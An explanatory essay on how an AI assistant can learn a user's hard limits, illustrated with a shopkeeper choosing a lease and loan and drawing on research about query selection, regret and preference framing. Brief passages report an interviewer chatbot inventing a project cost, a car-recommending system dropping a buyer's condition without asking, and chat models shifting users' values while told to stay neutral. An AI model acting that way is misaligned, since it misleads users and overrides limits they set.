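Some limits need a figure that the user cannot produce on demand. The shopkeeper may not know the longest lease she would accept, but she can answer questions about particular leases. Suppose the rent is fixed and there is no early exit. Asked whether she would sign for 30 months, she says no. She says yes to 15 months and barely yes to 22, so her limit lies between 22 and 30 months. Each answer halves the remaining range, so five questions narrow a range of 60 months to about two.

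When the limit is a probability, the system should divide the range by ratios. Suppose it searches between zero and 10 per cent, and the highest risk the user would accept is one in 100,000. If each question halves the percentage, she will say no five times, and her answers will show only that her cap is below about 0.3 per cent. If the system instead searches between one in ten and one in a million, and each question takes the midpoint on a scale of powers of ten, the first question will be about a risk of roughly one in 3,200. After five answers, the highest and lowest remaining values will differ by a factor of only about 1.4.

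An early mistake can ruin the search. If the shopkeeper carelessly says yes to 30 months, she will then say no to 45, 37, 34 and 32, and the search will end just above 30. A run of identical answers like this is a good reason to ask about 30 again.

More seriously, the search always produces a number, even when the user has no threshold. Someone who refuses to pledge her house at any risk should not have to answer questions about a one-in-3,200 risk. Bartels and Medin's students also showed that a series of amounts can make people assume that some trade will take place. The system should first ask whether any amount would be acceptable, and search only if the answer is yes. It also has to hold the reward constant, or it will confuse a change in the user's limit with a change in the offer.

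### Starting from failure

Managers sometimes hold a "premortem", in which they imagine that a project has failed and explain why. An assistant can ask a user to do the same: "It is two years from now, and you wish you had never signed the lease. What happened?" The shopkeeper might answer, "My brother fell ill, I took over his days with Dad, and the landlord fined me for closing."

She probably wouldn't have listed that under "things that must not happen", because none of the events is a disaster by itself. Her story shows that the lease must let her close for a family emergency, which is a condition the system can check. The format works best for harms that arise in several steps, and it may also reveal harm to her own health, which she tends to leave out.

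The exercise's main fault is that a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. A fire, for example, is easy to imagine and possible under any plan. After each story, the system can ask the user, "Would you reject the plan because of this, or would insurance be enough?" It can also ask her to imagine that she never opened the shop and regrets it, so that the exercise doesn't produce only reasons against acting.

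### Reading the limit back

The system can write out any limit it has learned and ask the user to correct it. Repeating her own words is of little use, because she will agree with them even if the system has misunderstood her. Stating the consequences helps more: "You won't sign anything that gives a lender a claim on your house. That rules out the bank loan. It still allows an unsecured loan, which puts the house at a small risk. Is that what you want?"

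The best evidence for showing users the system's version of their rules comes from *VeriPlan*. Without this feature, ratings of usefulness (*p* = .009), satisfaction and performance all fell. Five of the 12 users gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misread their rules and they could not correct the mistakes. Others valued the feature because they had typed their wishes in no particular order and could now see whether anything was missing.

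A system can also read back a limit it has inferred from a user's choices. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), about 450 people judged moral dilemmas and a similar number judged films. Both groups then rated written summaries of the preferences a model had inferred. One version of the method let people affirm or remove statements. For the shopkeeper, a statement might be, "You seem to avoid any plan with a loan." She could remove it and explain that she only avoids loans secured on the house.

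Users may approve the wording of a limit and wrongly assume that the plan respects it. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people accepted 60 per cent of the answers that followed a preference they had just expressed but broke a requirement on the same point, compared with 43 per cent when the broken requirement concerned a different point. The assistant can make checking easier by showing each limit beside the relevant clause of the loan or lease.

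### Language models as interviewers

A language model can use all these formats in one conversation and word each question to fit the last answer. In 2023, Li and colleagues named this approach generative active task elicitation, where "generative" means that the model writes its own questions instead of choosing from a fixed set. They compared invented cases for the person to judge, yes-or-no questions, and open questions in a study with 388 participants.

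The interviews did better than people's own written descriptions in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better in every subject tested, although too few people answered the moral questions to be sure of that result. They may do well because people can answer many of them in five minutes. This supports following the first open question about limits with short questions about specific acts, such as "Would you sign a personal guarantee?"

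Later work has mostly tried to train better interviewers. *TO-GATE* (2025) penalises a model for ineffective questions and adds a component that summarises the answers. It reports the best results so far on standard tests of preference elicitation, but GPT-4 generated the conversations, and real people may answer differently. The interviewer in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) learned to ask broad questions about films, such as genre and decade, before asking about details such as humour and special effects. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) has the model simulate possible answers before it chooses a question.

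*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes, for comparison, a simple interviewer model that is told to record only preferences the user has given evidence for and to leave out anything the user has no strong view on. This rule is worth copying because, without it, a model that knows the shopkeeper cares for her father might add "no evening work" to her limits, though she has never said so.

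Models also miss some kinds of wishes almost entirely. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) tests how well they can find out what a client wants from a piece of software by asking questions. They uncovered a moderate share of the unstated requirements about content and functions, but almost every model uncovered less than 1 per cent of those about visual style. A limit such as "We don't borrow in my family" could be just as easy to miss, because it concerns the person more than how a loan works.

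An interviewer can also do harm by saying too much. In one of the interviews in *LLMREI* (2025), the user asked a chatbot what the project would cost, and it named a price without any reliable basis. If the shopkeeper asked how likely she was to lose her house and the system invented a figure, she might base her limit on it.

People also differ in how they like to answer. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) reports that responses to different kinds of question seemed to vary more between users than between tasks. The researchers then followed three of the participants through at least six further sessions each, but three people are too few to show which format suits whom. Even so, an assistant can easily let someone who dislikes open questions choose a list instead.

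In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each about their values, fears and ways of coping. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas. GPT-5 predicted 40.0 per cent of their answers correctly when given the full interview and 39.2 per cent when given no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer scored 40.7 per cent. Follow-up questions that the model adapted to each person did no better than four fixed ones.

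The researchers used a language model to check wrong predictions against the interviews. In 85 per cent of the cases it checked, it found nothing in the interview that pointed to the person's choice over the alternatives, and a second model largely agreed. The interviews did help GPT-5 guess people's personality types. People had described what they were like, but had rarely said what they would do in situations like those in the dilemmas.

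The study is evidence against the idea that an assistant could work out someone's limits by getting to know her in general. It doesn't show that people cannot state their limits, because the interviewer had not asked about them. Su and colleagues recommend short questions that resemble the decision itself and ask about past behaviour rather than ideals. The shopkeeper's assistant could ask, "The last time money was short, what did you refuse to give up?" If she once sold her car to avoid borrowing against the house, the assistant would learn more that is relevant to the bank loan from that answer than from an hour of questions about her attitude to risk.

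## Choosing which questions to ask

The shopkeeper's assistant can't ask her about everything. The loan agreement, the lease and the insurance policy might together contain 30 things she could object to. Asking about all of them, at 20 seconds each, would take ten minutes, and she would face a new list with the next decision. If she can permit or refuse each of the 30, there are over a billion possible sets of answers, too many for the assistant to prepare a plan for each. However, most of her answers would not change the plan.

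### Which answers could change the plan

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues worked out which answers matter to a household robot. They describe the robot's surroundings as a list of features, such as whether a carpet is clean or where a box stands. The robot knows it may change some features, which are called free, and knows it may not change others, which are called locked. All other features are unknown, and the robot treats them as locked until the user permits the change.

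In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet, which the robot would dirty. The next two routes avoid the carpet, but both require opening a closed door and moving a box, a different box on each route. The slowest route goes around both boxes and only requires opening the door. There is also a third box and another closed door that no sensible route would disturb.

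An unknown feature is worth asking about only if, for some set of answers, the best plan those answers permit would change that feature. The carpet, the first door and the first two boxes meet this condition, but the third box and the other door don't, so the robot never has to ask about them. It also has no reason to ask about either of the first two boxes unless it is allowed to open the first door.

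To find the relevant features, the robot first plans as if it could change everything. That plan crosses the carpet, so the robot lists the carpet as relevant. It then plans again with the carpet locked, finds a route that moves a box and opens the door, and adds both to the list. It keeps planning with different combinations of the listed features locked until no new features appear. Four relevant features make 16 combinations, but the robot has to plan for only five because those results settle the other 11.

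An adviser can treat contracts in the same way. If the shopkeeper allowed everything, plan A would earn the most, but it requires pledging the house, so the adviser should ask about that first. If she refuses, the arcade is the best remaining plan, and the adviser should ask whether she would accept the length of its lease. It doesn't need to ask about a subletting clause if none of the plans involves a subtenant.

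### The query with the smallest regret

There may still be too many relevant features to ask about. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot already has one permitted plan. To look for a better one, it may interrupt the user once and ask about at most *k* features.

Let *Q* be the features in the query and *C* the unknown features that the user would in fact let the robot change. After the answer, the robot may change the features it already knew to be free and those in both *Q* and *C*. Write *u*(*Q*, *C*) for the value of the best plan within those permissions. The maximum regret of a query is

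MR(*Q*) = max over *Q*′ and *C* of [*u*(*Q*′, *C*) − *u*(*Q*, *C*)]

where *Q*′ is any other query of the same size. The robot asks the query with the smallest MR(*Q*). In words, it supposes for each query that the user's wishes turn out in the most awkward way, so that a different query would have led to a much better plan. It then picks the query for which this worst gap is smallest.

Suppose the assistant has found that the market unit breaks none of the shopkeeper's limits. Three other plans would earn more, but each needs something she has not yet permitted. She can carry out only one plan. The figures are invented.

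| Plan | Gain over five years | What she would have to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Market unit as it stands | £40,000 | Nothing further |
| Market unit with more stock | £46,000 | Selling her car |
| Market unit open on Saturdays | £52,000 | Swapping a care day with her brother, who is willing |
| Two market units | £60,000 | Drawing on her pension and borrowing from a friend |

If the system can ask about only one thing, it should ask about the care day. At worst, she refuses the swap but would have sold the car, and she misses out on £6,000. If it asks only about the car or only about the pension, she could miss out on £12,000. A yes about the pension is no use unless the system also knows whether she would borrow from a friend.

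If the system can ask about two things, the best pair is the pension and the friend's loan, with a maximum regret of £12,000. Any other pair could miss the two units and cost her £20,000. The best pair doesn't include the care day, which was the best single question, so a system that chose the best single question first and then added a second would miss it.

The rule comes from work on how much people value different outcomes. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, proposed yes-or-no queries about whether an outcome is worth at least a given amount, and used regret to decide which amounts to ask about. They preferred regret to the maximin rule, which judges a plan by its worst possible result and tends to be too conservative. Maximin would not help the system choose a question for the shopkeeper, because whichever one it asks, the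 worst result is that she refuses everything and keeps the £40,000 plan.

All the regrets in this example are missed gains. The system acts only on permissions she has given, so a badly chosen question can cost her money but cannot by itself lead the system to break a limit.

Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets and at least one route that avoided them all. Across 1,500 layouts, it found queries as good as those from an exhaustive search, with less computation. A faster greedy method did well when the query covered very few carpets, and even a random choice was good when the query could cover nearly all of them. Their algorithm had its largest advantage when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four. When the researchers made the simulated user very likely to refuse, asking rarely helped, whichever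 method chose the query.

### When the system has no permitted plan

The shopkeeper may have no safe plan to fall back on. For this situation, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) describes a robot that asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a permitted plan or proves that none exists. If none exists, it tells the user that it cannot reach the goal safely. The robot starts with an estimate of how likely the user is to permit each change and tries to keep the average number of questions low.

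Their smallest example has two plans. The first changes features 1 and 2, and the second changes features 1 and 3. The user permits changing feature 1 with probability 0.5 and features 2 and 3 with probability 0.6 each. For the shopkeeper, feature 1 could be taking out any loan, feature 2 opening on Sundays and feature 3 taking on a business partner.

An obvious heuristic is to pick the plan that she is most likely to permit and start with the part she is most likely to accept. Both plans have a 0.3 chance, so the system would begin with Sundays or the partner. It does better to begin with the loan, because a refusal rules out both plans at once:

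```
Would you take out a loan?
├── No (0.5): stop, no plan is permitted               1 question
└── Yes (0.5): Would you open on Sundays?
    ├── Yes (0.6): stop, the first plan is permitted   2 questions
    └── No (0.4): Would you take on a partner?
        ├── Yes (0.6): the second plan is permitted    3 questions
        └── No (0.4): no plan is permitted             3 questions
```

The average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7 questions. Now suppose the system follows the heuristic and asks about Sundays first. If she says yes, it asks about the loan and stops after two questions, whatever she answers. If she says no, it asks about the partner. If she says no again, it stops after two questions, but if she says yes, it also asks about the loan. The average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3) = 2.24 questions.

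With many features, the system cannot compare every possible tree, so the researchers use two lists instead. The first gives the features that each plan needs, here {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Once the user has refused something in every set on this list, no plan is left. The second gives the smallest sets of refusals that would block every plan, here {1} and {2, 3}. These are called irreducible infeasible sets, and permitting any one feature in such a set makes a plan possible if the user also permits everything outside it. Once she has permitted something in every set on the second list, the system has a plan.

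A good question makes progress on both lists. The simpler of the paper's two scores for a question is

P(yes) × share of blocking sets that a yes removes + P(no) × share of plans that a no removes

The loan scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Sundays and the partner each score 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.5, so the system asks about the loan first.

This score can mislead when one outcome is much more likely than the other. Suppose the shopkeeper has a 0.9 chance of agreeing to borrow, but only a 0.1 chance of agreeing to Sundays and a 0.1 chance of agreeing to a partner. The score still puts the loan question first, and the system needs 2.71 questions on average. Asking about Sundays and then the partner lowers the average to 2.09, because the shopkeeper will probably refuse both, which rules out every plan. The paper's second score allows for this by estimating the probability that a permitted plan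 exists.

In simulations with up to 14 carpets, both scores led to nearly as few questions as the best possible tree. With 14 carpets, finding that tree took about 41 seconds per question, and computing the scores took far less. The second score came closer to the best result than the first and took only slightly longer.

### What the calculations assume

Both methods start from a list of features that the user understands and a complete model of what each action does. The features of a contract are harder to list than those of a room. If nobody has told the assistant that the arcade has no lift, it can't ask whether the shopkeeper's father must be able to visit. It would then approve a plan that breaks a limit neither of them had mentioned. The assistant therefore still needs to ask an open question, however well it chooses the closed ones.

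The methods also assume that her answers are independent, but real answers are often related. If she would either accept both Sundays and a partner or refuse both, her answer about Sundays would make the question about a partner unnecessary, and the average in the example would fall from 1.7 to 1.5.

Every answer counts as true, even though people's answers can depend on how the question is worded. Each feature is either free or locked, which doesn't fit a shared cap like the shopkeeper's 0.5 per cent, where allowing one risk leaves less of the cap for others.

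Zhang and colleagues considered one kind of partial permission, in which a user lets the robot open a door as long as it closes the door before finishing. With this option added, their method prioritized asking about the carpet over asking whether the robot could leave the door open, because closing the door took only one extra step. An adviser could likewise ask, "Would you sign the lease if you could leave after a year?" But if the landlord would add that option at almost no cost, the adviser should get it added and ask about something else.

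### Learning from a rejected plan

A language model does not need a complete list of questions because it can learn a limit from a complaint. Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, give the example of a user who rejects a film by saying, "I wanted something from the 90s." The remark also rules out many other films. But if the model misunderstands a remark and applies the wrong limit from then on, it may never show the user the right film.

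Their algorithm, TRACE, therefore treats each limit it extracts as a guess. It makes several new suggestions that satisfy the guess and adopts the limit only if no reply contradicts it. It then looks for the next limit among the remaining options. The adopted limits form a path down a tree, with fewer options at each step.

The researchers measured the benefit of feedback that names the limit. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with three true limits, they raised the number of candidate limits from 9 to 60. When the feedback showed only whether a guess contradicted the candidate under test, the average number of candidates that TRACE tested rose from 9 to 51, and its success rate fell from 100 to 74 per cent. When the feedback could also name a limit, the average rose from 4 to 18 and the success rate stayed at 99 per cent or above. So if the shopkeeper rejects a plan, asking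 "What is wrong with it?" is likely to save several further questions.

In a film recommendation task, TRACE succeeded 73 per cent of the time with at most 20 suggestions and 86 per cent with at most 60, while the best comparison methods reached 42 and 48 per cent. When the researchers replaced half of the limits in the feedback with false ones, TRACE still succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for a method that adopted each limit immediately. The feedback came from test software, and the comparison methods ran on a small model, Qwen3-4B, so a stronger model might narrow the gap. When TRACE began with up to two correct limits, its success rate with at most 20 suggestions rose to 90 per cent, which supports asking users for their limits first.

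Testing a preference before adopting it works for films, where a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds. When the harm would be serious, as when the shopkeeper says that she cannot lose the house, the system should apply the limit at once and find out afterwards whether she meant something narrower. Testing first, as TRACE does, is more useful for limits that she has only hinted at, such as a dislike of the arcade that may come from its rent, its hours or its landlord.

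### When no question is needed

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a missing answer matters. If one action is acceptable whatever the answer is, the model should act. If every possible answer leaves some acceptable action, but no single action is acceptable under all of them, it should ask. If the limits rule out every option, more questions about preferences cannot help, and it should propose changing the limits.

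In one of their examples, four people choose among four flats. Each person ranks the flats, and the rule is to minimise the worst rank that anyone gives the chosen flat. Suppose the model lacks one resident's preference between the first and third flats. The first flat wins either way, so the model doesn't need to ask. If the missing preference is between the first and second flats, it decides which of them wins, so the model should ask that resident.

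On 4,320 tasks of this kind, GPT-6 Astra chose the right step 92.6 per cent of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 occurred on tasks where it already had enough information to act. The same was true of 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 errors. Both models were good at recognising when they had to ask, but worse at recognising when they could act without asking.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Zhang, Bao and colleagues that assistants asked about fewer than 11 per cent of vague requests. The results probably differ because the benchmark listed asking as a permitted response, while someone who wants help with a purchase rarely invites questions. Training a model to ask more could therefore correct one fault and worsen the other.

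A better remedy may be to have the model check what each answer would change. The researchers told the models more clearly what a response had to contain and asked for evidence such as the best action under each possible preference. On 2,160 tasks, Astra's share of correct decisions rose from 92.6 to 97.6 per cent and Claude's from 85.7 to 94.2 per cent. Before each question, the shopkeeper's assistant could likewise work out its advice for a yes and for a no, and ask only if the two differ.

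### Limits that cannot all be met

In another case, the group choosing a flat will pay at most 7,000 in rent and travel for at most 18 minutes, but no flat meets both limits. Raising either the rent limit to 10,000 or the travel limit to 52 minutes would make one flat available. Either change counts as a minimal repair in the benchmark, which doesn't rank them. Only the residents can decide whether an extra 3,000 in rent is worse than an extra 34 minutes of travel.

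In the main test, Astra recognised that all 720 tasks without a solution were unsolvable. None of its answers to these tasks passed the full check on the repair, partly because the instructions did not make clear where to put the resulting choice. In the smaller set of tasks, explicit instructions raised its share of fully correct answers, across all kinds of answer, from 51 to 94 per cent.

In *AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026), a simulated buyer asks for a car and sets conditions, such as a maximum price or a minimum year, that no car in the catalogue meets. The system estimates from the conversation which condition matters least to the buyer, drops it without asking and recommends a car. After training, one version of the system dropped the right condition in 56 per cent of cases, and another recommended the right car in 48 per cent. Random guessing would find the right condition about a third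 of the time, since the buyers set two or four conditions. The test set had only about 25 requests. The model was also small, so a larger one may do better.

The study shows that an easy-to-find repair is often the wrong one. On the hardest requests, a comparison method that used a logical check to find a repair recommended a car every time, but it dropped the right condition in only 15 per cent of cases when used with the same model before training.

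The conditions in these requests were preferences, and a buyer who is offered a slightly older car can see its age and turn it down. Dropping a hard limit without permission is different, even if the system correctly identifies the least important one. The shopkeeper has said that no benefit would justify the harm, so the system cannot treat her limit as a weak preference just because her other limits matter more. If it recommends a plan without mentioning the change, she may sign believing that her limit still applies. In the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, a constraint on side effects "cannot be relaxed without user permission", so the robot stops when it has no permitted plan.

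The system can continue the conversation even when the user's limits rule out every plan. Suppose the shopkeeper adds two limits: she will not borrow any money, and she will not sign a lease longer than a quarter. Plans A and C both need a loan, and plan B needs a longer lease, so no plan is left. The two new limits form an irreducible infeasible set, because together they rule out all three plans, but dropping either one makes a plan available. Her refusal to pledge the house is not part of this set. Dropping it would not help while she refuses all loans, so the system need not ask about it.

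The system can then say, "None of these three plans avoids both a loan and a longer lease. The market unit needs a small loan, and the arcade requires a lease of at least a year. Would you change either limit, or would you rather wait until you have saved enough to open without a loan?" The option to wait matters because people relax their limits more readily when every choice they see breaks one. The system has still succeeded if she keeps both limits and decides not to open a shop this year.

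### What past choices leave open

The system could avoid questions by studying what the shopkeeper has done before. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a system can learn about limits this way. In its example, drivers are going to different places but follow the same rules, such as keeping their distance from other cars. The system knows that every drive was safe, but it doesn't know the rules or what each driver wants.

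Their method describes each way of driving by a list of average quantities and assumes that every rule caps some weighted sum of them. If two ways of driving stay under all the caps, so does any mixture of them. The system therefore restricts itself to mixtures of the ways of driving it has seen, which the researchers prove are all safe. They also prove that adding any other behaviour would lose that guarantee, because some set of rules would allow every drive the system has seen and still forbid that behaviour.

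This result restricts what anyone can infer from a person's record, because her past choices may never have tested her limits. Suppose the shopkeeper has signed leases of 6 and 12 months. If her only limit is on length, a 9-month lease is acceptable. But the system cannot infer whether she would accept 18 months, because her record fits a limit of 12 months, a limit of 24 and no limit at all. Similarly, if she has never borrowed against her house, she may refuse to do so, or she may never have needed the money.

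More observations help if people go right up to their limits. Lindner and colleagues show that when drivers do nearly as well as the rules allow, a system that observes enough of them can find the best permitted plan for similar journeys. But people tend to stay well away from the harms they fear most. Someone who could not bear to lose her house may never have come close to risking it, so her past choices may provide the least evidence about her most serious limit.

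The guarantee also holds only if every observed act was acceptable. If the shopkeeper once guaranteed a cousin's loan and regretted it for years, the system would conclude that she doesn't mind guaranteeing loans. Leaving limits out of the model would be worse. The researchers prove that a system which explains people's behaviour only by what they want can produce unsafe plans, even after observing perfect behaviour.

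Her record is still useful for choosing questions. The 2020 method needs an estimate of how likely she is to permit each change, and 20 years without a loan suggest she is unlikely to permit borrowing. If several plans need a loan, the system should ask about it early. Her record is not enough reason to skip the question, because she may have changed her mind or may never have had a reason to borrow until now.

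### The cost of asking and the cost of guessing

When the system doesn't ask the shopkeeper whether she would allow an action, it has to guess. Wrongly assuming that she would may lead to a harm she said no money could justify. If the system wrongly assumes she would refuse, she only misses out on a gain, which it can measure in money without putting a price on the harm.

Suppose the AI thinks there is an even chance that she would swap a care day with her brother, which would raise her gain from £40,000 to £52,000. Asking her is worth £6,000 on average, which clearly justifies a minute of her time. A question with a one in ten chance of saving her £200 is worth £20 on average, and she might reasonably prefer not to be asked. Minor questions also do harm if she checks the advice less carefully after answering them, as participants did in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

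An adviser can treat a short list of serious steps, such as pledging property, guaranteeing someone else's debt or breaking a promise, as off-limits unless the user agrees to them, and treat ordinary consequences as acceptable unless she objects. It can't apply the stricter default to every consequence she doesn't mention. The list will sometimes be wrong for a particular user, who may care more about keeping her business's name than about a small guarantee. An open question at the start gives her a chance to say so.

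The default is also less safe when circumstances can change without the system acting. In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 model, nothing in the house changes unless the robot changes it, so doing nothing is harmless. But suppose the shopkeeper has forbidden her assistant to spend more than £500 without her approval, and a £700 insurance premium falls due while she is in hospital and can't answer. The assistant must either break her limit or let the policy lapse, after which a fire could ruin her. It can avoid this choice only by anticipating the premium and asking her about it before she goes in.

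## How wording, order and the asker change the answer

The shopkeeper might refuse a loan when the system asks one way and accept it when the system asks another. The methods for choosing questions don't account for this, because they treat whatever she says as a fact about her.

### Is there a settled value to find?

*Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*, a 1991 article by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, describes a range of views. At one end, people already have an answer to any question about what they value, and an interviewer only has to avoid distorting it. At the other, they have a few basic values, such as safety or loyalty, and have to work out what these imply whenever someone asks about a particular case.

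*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) is closer to the second view. It opens with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks people are often like the third umpire and build their preferences while they answer, especially when a choice is important, complex and unfamiliar, as with a job, a home or an operation.

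The shopkeeper probably held part of her limit before the interview and formed the rest during it. She could say without calculating that she cannot lose the house. But few people have a figure like "0.5 per cent until the end of 2031" in their heads, and she produced one because the system required it. A different interview might have led to a different number, though the house would still have been her first concern.

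*Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods* (Fischhoff, 2005) divides answering into four tasks: specifying the question, understanding its terms, working out a specific value from more general ones, and expressing that value. The shopkeeper could fail at any of them. She may not know what a personal guarantee is, or she may know what she wants but not how to express it as a percentage.

### Choosing and pricing

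Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one of the best-known experiments on this problem in a Las Vegas casino in 1973. As Slovic describes it, players saw pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth nine chips on average. Players chose the two bets about equally often. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer bet asked more for the riskier one.

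A likely reason is that a price is an amount of money, so it draws attention to the amounts a bet can pay. Reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners instead of money. The effect persisted when the economists David Grether and Charles Plott dealt with 13 possible flaws in the earlier experiments. Later researchers eliminated it in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but the shopkeeper will sign only one lease, so she cannot learn by repetition.

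Tversky, Sattath and Slovic found an even larger gap in 1988, using two road-safety programmes. One would cost $55 million a year and leave 500 casualties; the other would cost $12 million and leave 570. When people chose between them, 67 per cent took the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same figures with one missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. People who choose can take the option that is better on the most important feature, which is easy to justify, while people who fill in a number have to weigh money against casualties explicitly.

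A system will therefore tend to find a hard constraint if it asks the shopkeeper to choose, and a price if it asks her for a figure. Suppose she refuses plan A and takes plan B, which implies that the house is worth at least £2.1 million to her. The system then asks what gain would make up for a 2 per cent chance of losing the house, and she says £6,000, which implies a value of £300,000. At that value, plan A would win easily. The way the system asked doesn't make either answer her true one. The system should show her the conflict and keep to her refusal until she has resolved it.

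### Descriptions and amounts

Answers can also change when only the description changes, which psychologists call a framing effect. Slovic gives the example of someone with $5,600 in the bank who mislays a $100 note. The loss hurts if she thinks about it on its own, but if she thinks about her total, $5,500 feels much like $5,600. A lender could tell the shopkeeper that 98 per cent of borrowers like her keep their homes, or that one in 50 loses theirs. If she accepts the risk when it is described the first way but rejects it when it is described the second way, she has not yet settled on a cap, and the system should show her both descriptions together before it records a cap.

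The range of figures shown can have a similar influence. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, points out that ratings of trade-offs are useful only if irrelevant factors such as this range do not affect them. A risk of 0.5 per cent looks much smaller on a scale that runs to 10 per cent than on one that stops at 0.5 per cent. The search for a cap described earlier needs a starting range, so the system could repeat the search with a different range and compare the results.

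Another problem is that people tend to give similar values to very different amounts of the same thing, which is called scope insensitivity. *Eliciting Environmental Values A Constructivist Approach* (Fischhoff, 1997) reports research on a proposed energy tax and a river clean-up. Respondents were sensitive to some of the differences that ought to matter but not to others, and several common explanations did not fit the results.

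This insensitivity is a fault in a price but expected in a rule about an act. If someone would pay the same to clean one river or ten, her answer doesn't show what a clean river is worth to her. But a woman who will not pledge her house should give the same answer for a loan of £10,000 and a loan of £60,000. If the shopkeeper caps the probability of losing her house at "half a per cent", and gives the same figure for losing her van, or for ten years instead of one, she probably means only that the risk should be very small. Asking her again about a different loss or period would reveal this.

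### Which reasons come first

Query theory explains some of these effects by the order in which reasons come to mind. Its originators, Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan, propose that people decide by asking themselves questions one at a time, such as "Why would I want this?" and "Why wouldn't I?" The first question gets the most attention and produces the most reasons. Those reasons then make it harder to think of reasons in response to the second question.

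Researchers first applied query theory to the finding that owners usually ask more for an object than buyers will pay. The theory attributes this gap to sellers thinking first about what is good about the object, while buyers think first about reasons not to buy it. The usual explanation is that people dislike losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. The researchers had people list their thoughts and scored the order from +1, when every favourable thought came first, to −1, when every unfavourable one did. Sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When the researchers told each group to begin with the kind of thoughts the other group usually had first, the price gap shrank or disappeared.

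If the same holds for limits, the shopkeeper will accept more risk after ten minutes on what the shop could earn than after ten minutes on what could go wrong. Asking for limits first would therefore favour caution, which is a good reason to do it when the harm is severe and caution would only reduce profit. For a minor decision, the system could start with what she hopes to gain.

Order had no significant overall effect in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), where people rated how important various qualities of AI responses were to them. An item's position in the list changed its rating by at most 1.4 points. But people can rate separate items without weighing the case for and against any of them, so this result doesn't test query theory's main claim.

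### A warning before the question

Survey answers can also be unreliable because they have no real consequences. Researchers sometimes begin a survey with a short "cheap talk" script, in which they tell people that hypothetical answers often differ from real choices and urge them to answer as if the choice were real. *Do we say what we do?* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2026) tested such a script on taboo trade-offs.

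Researchers asked 651 Dutch adults to choose between organ transplant policies that differed in the number of deaths on the waiting list, patients' quality of life after a transplant, and the increase in everyone's monthly health premium. A trade-off was taboo if a policy had a lower premium but more deaths or a worse quality of life. One group read no script, a second read a script, and a third read the script and answered a follow-up question. The researchers used the choices to estimate what people would pay for each result.

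The script lowered the amount people would pay to prevent 100 deaths from €3.72 a month to €2.79, or to €2.39 with the follow-up question. It didn't lower what the whole sample would pay to avoid a taboo trade-off, which was close to zero even without the script. That average concealed a difference between religious and non-religious respondents:

| Estimated monthly payment to avoid a taboo trade-off | No script | Script | Script and follow-up |
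|---|---|---|---|
| Religious respondents | €3.79 | −€0.57 | €0.70 |
| Non-religious respondents | −€2.90 | about €1.40 | about €2.00 |

A negative figure means people would want compensation for avoiding the trade. The last two figures in the non-religious respondents' row, which follow from the paper's own estimates, suggest that this group moved in the opposite direction, although the paper describes them as largely unaffected.

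Nobody in the experiment paid anything, so it cannot show which answers were closer to what people would do. It also estimates average sums, and Smeele and colleagues point out that a high average could come from people who value lives highly or from people who refuse the trade on principle. A lower average is therefore weak evidence that anyone gave up a limit.

The shopkeeper's decision is real, but some of the system's questions will be about loans that nobody has offered her. For those, it could add, "Answer as if you had to sign tomorrow." The script also encouraged people to consider what else they could do with the money. The system should be more careful about reminding her of that, because it invites her to make a trade when the system is trying to find out whether she would make one at all.

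### When a language model asks

A language model can influence people more than a printed form can, because it replies to what they say. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether this happens even when the model is told to stay neutral. They had 200 American adults write advice to people with real dilemmas, such as whether to move to another city for a better-paid job when one's partner likes the city they live in now. Before writing about one of the dilemmas, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The model had to help them reason without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the same dilemma.

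Everyone completed a questionnaire about their values before this stage, just after it, and again after a further dilemma without AI. Compared with reading the summary, talking to a model shifted people's priorities towards their own interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. The three models had similar effects. Most of the shift came from people giving more weight to their own success, and they did not report a comparable fall in concern for others. The difference had disappeared by the final questionnaire. The conversations took almost four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain part of the result.

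How much participants liked or trusted the assistant, or thought it intelligent, did not significantly predict how far their values moved. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated an AI interviewer as impartial, but their ratings similarly do not show whether it changed their answers.

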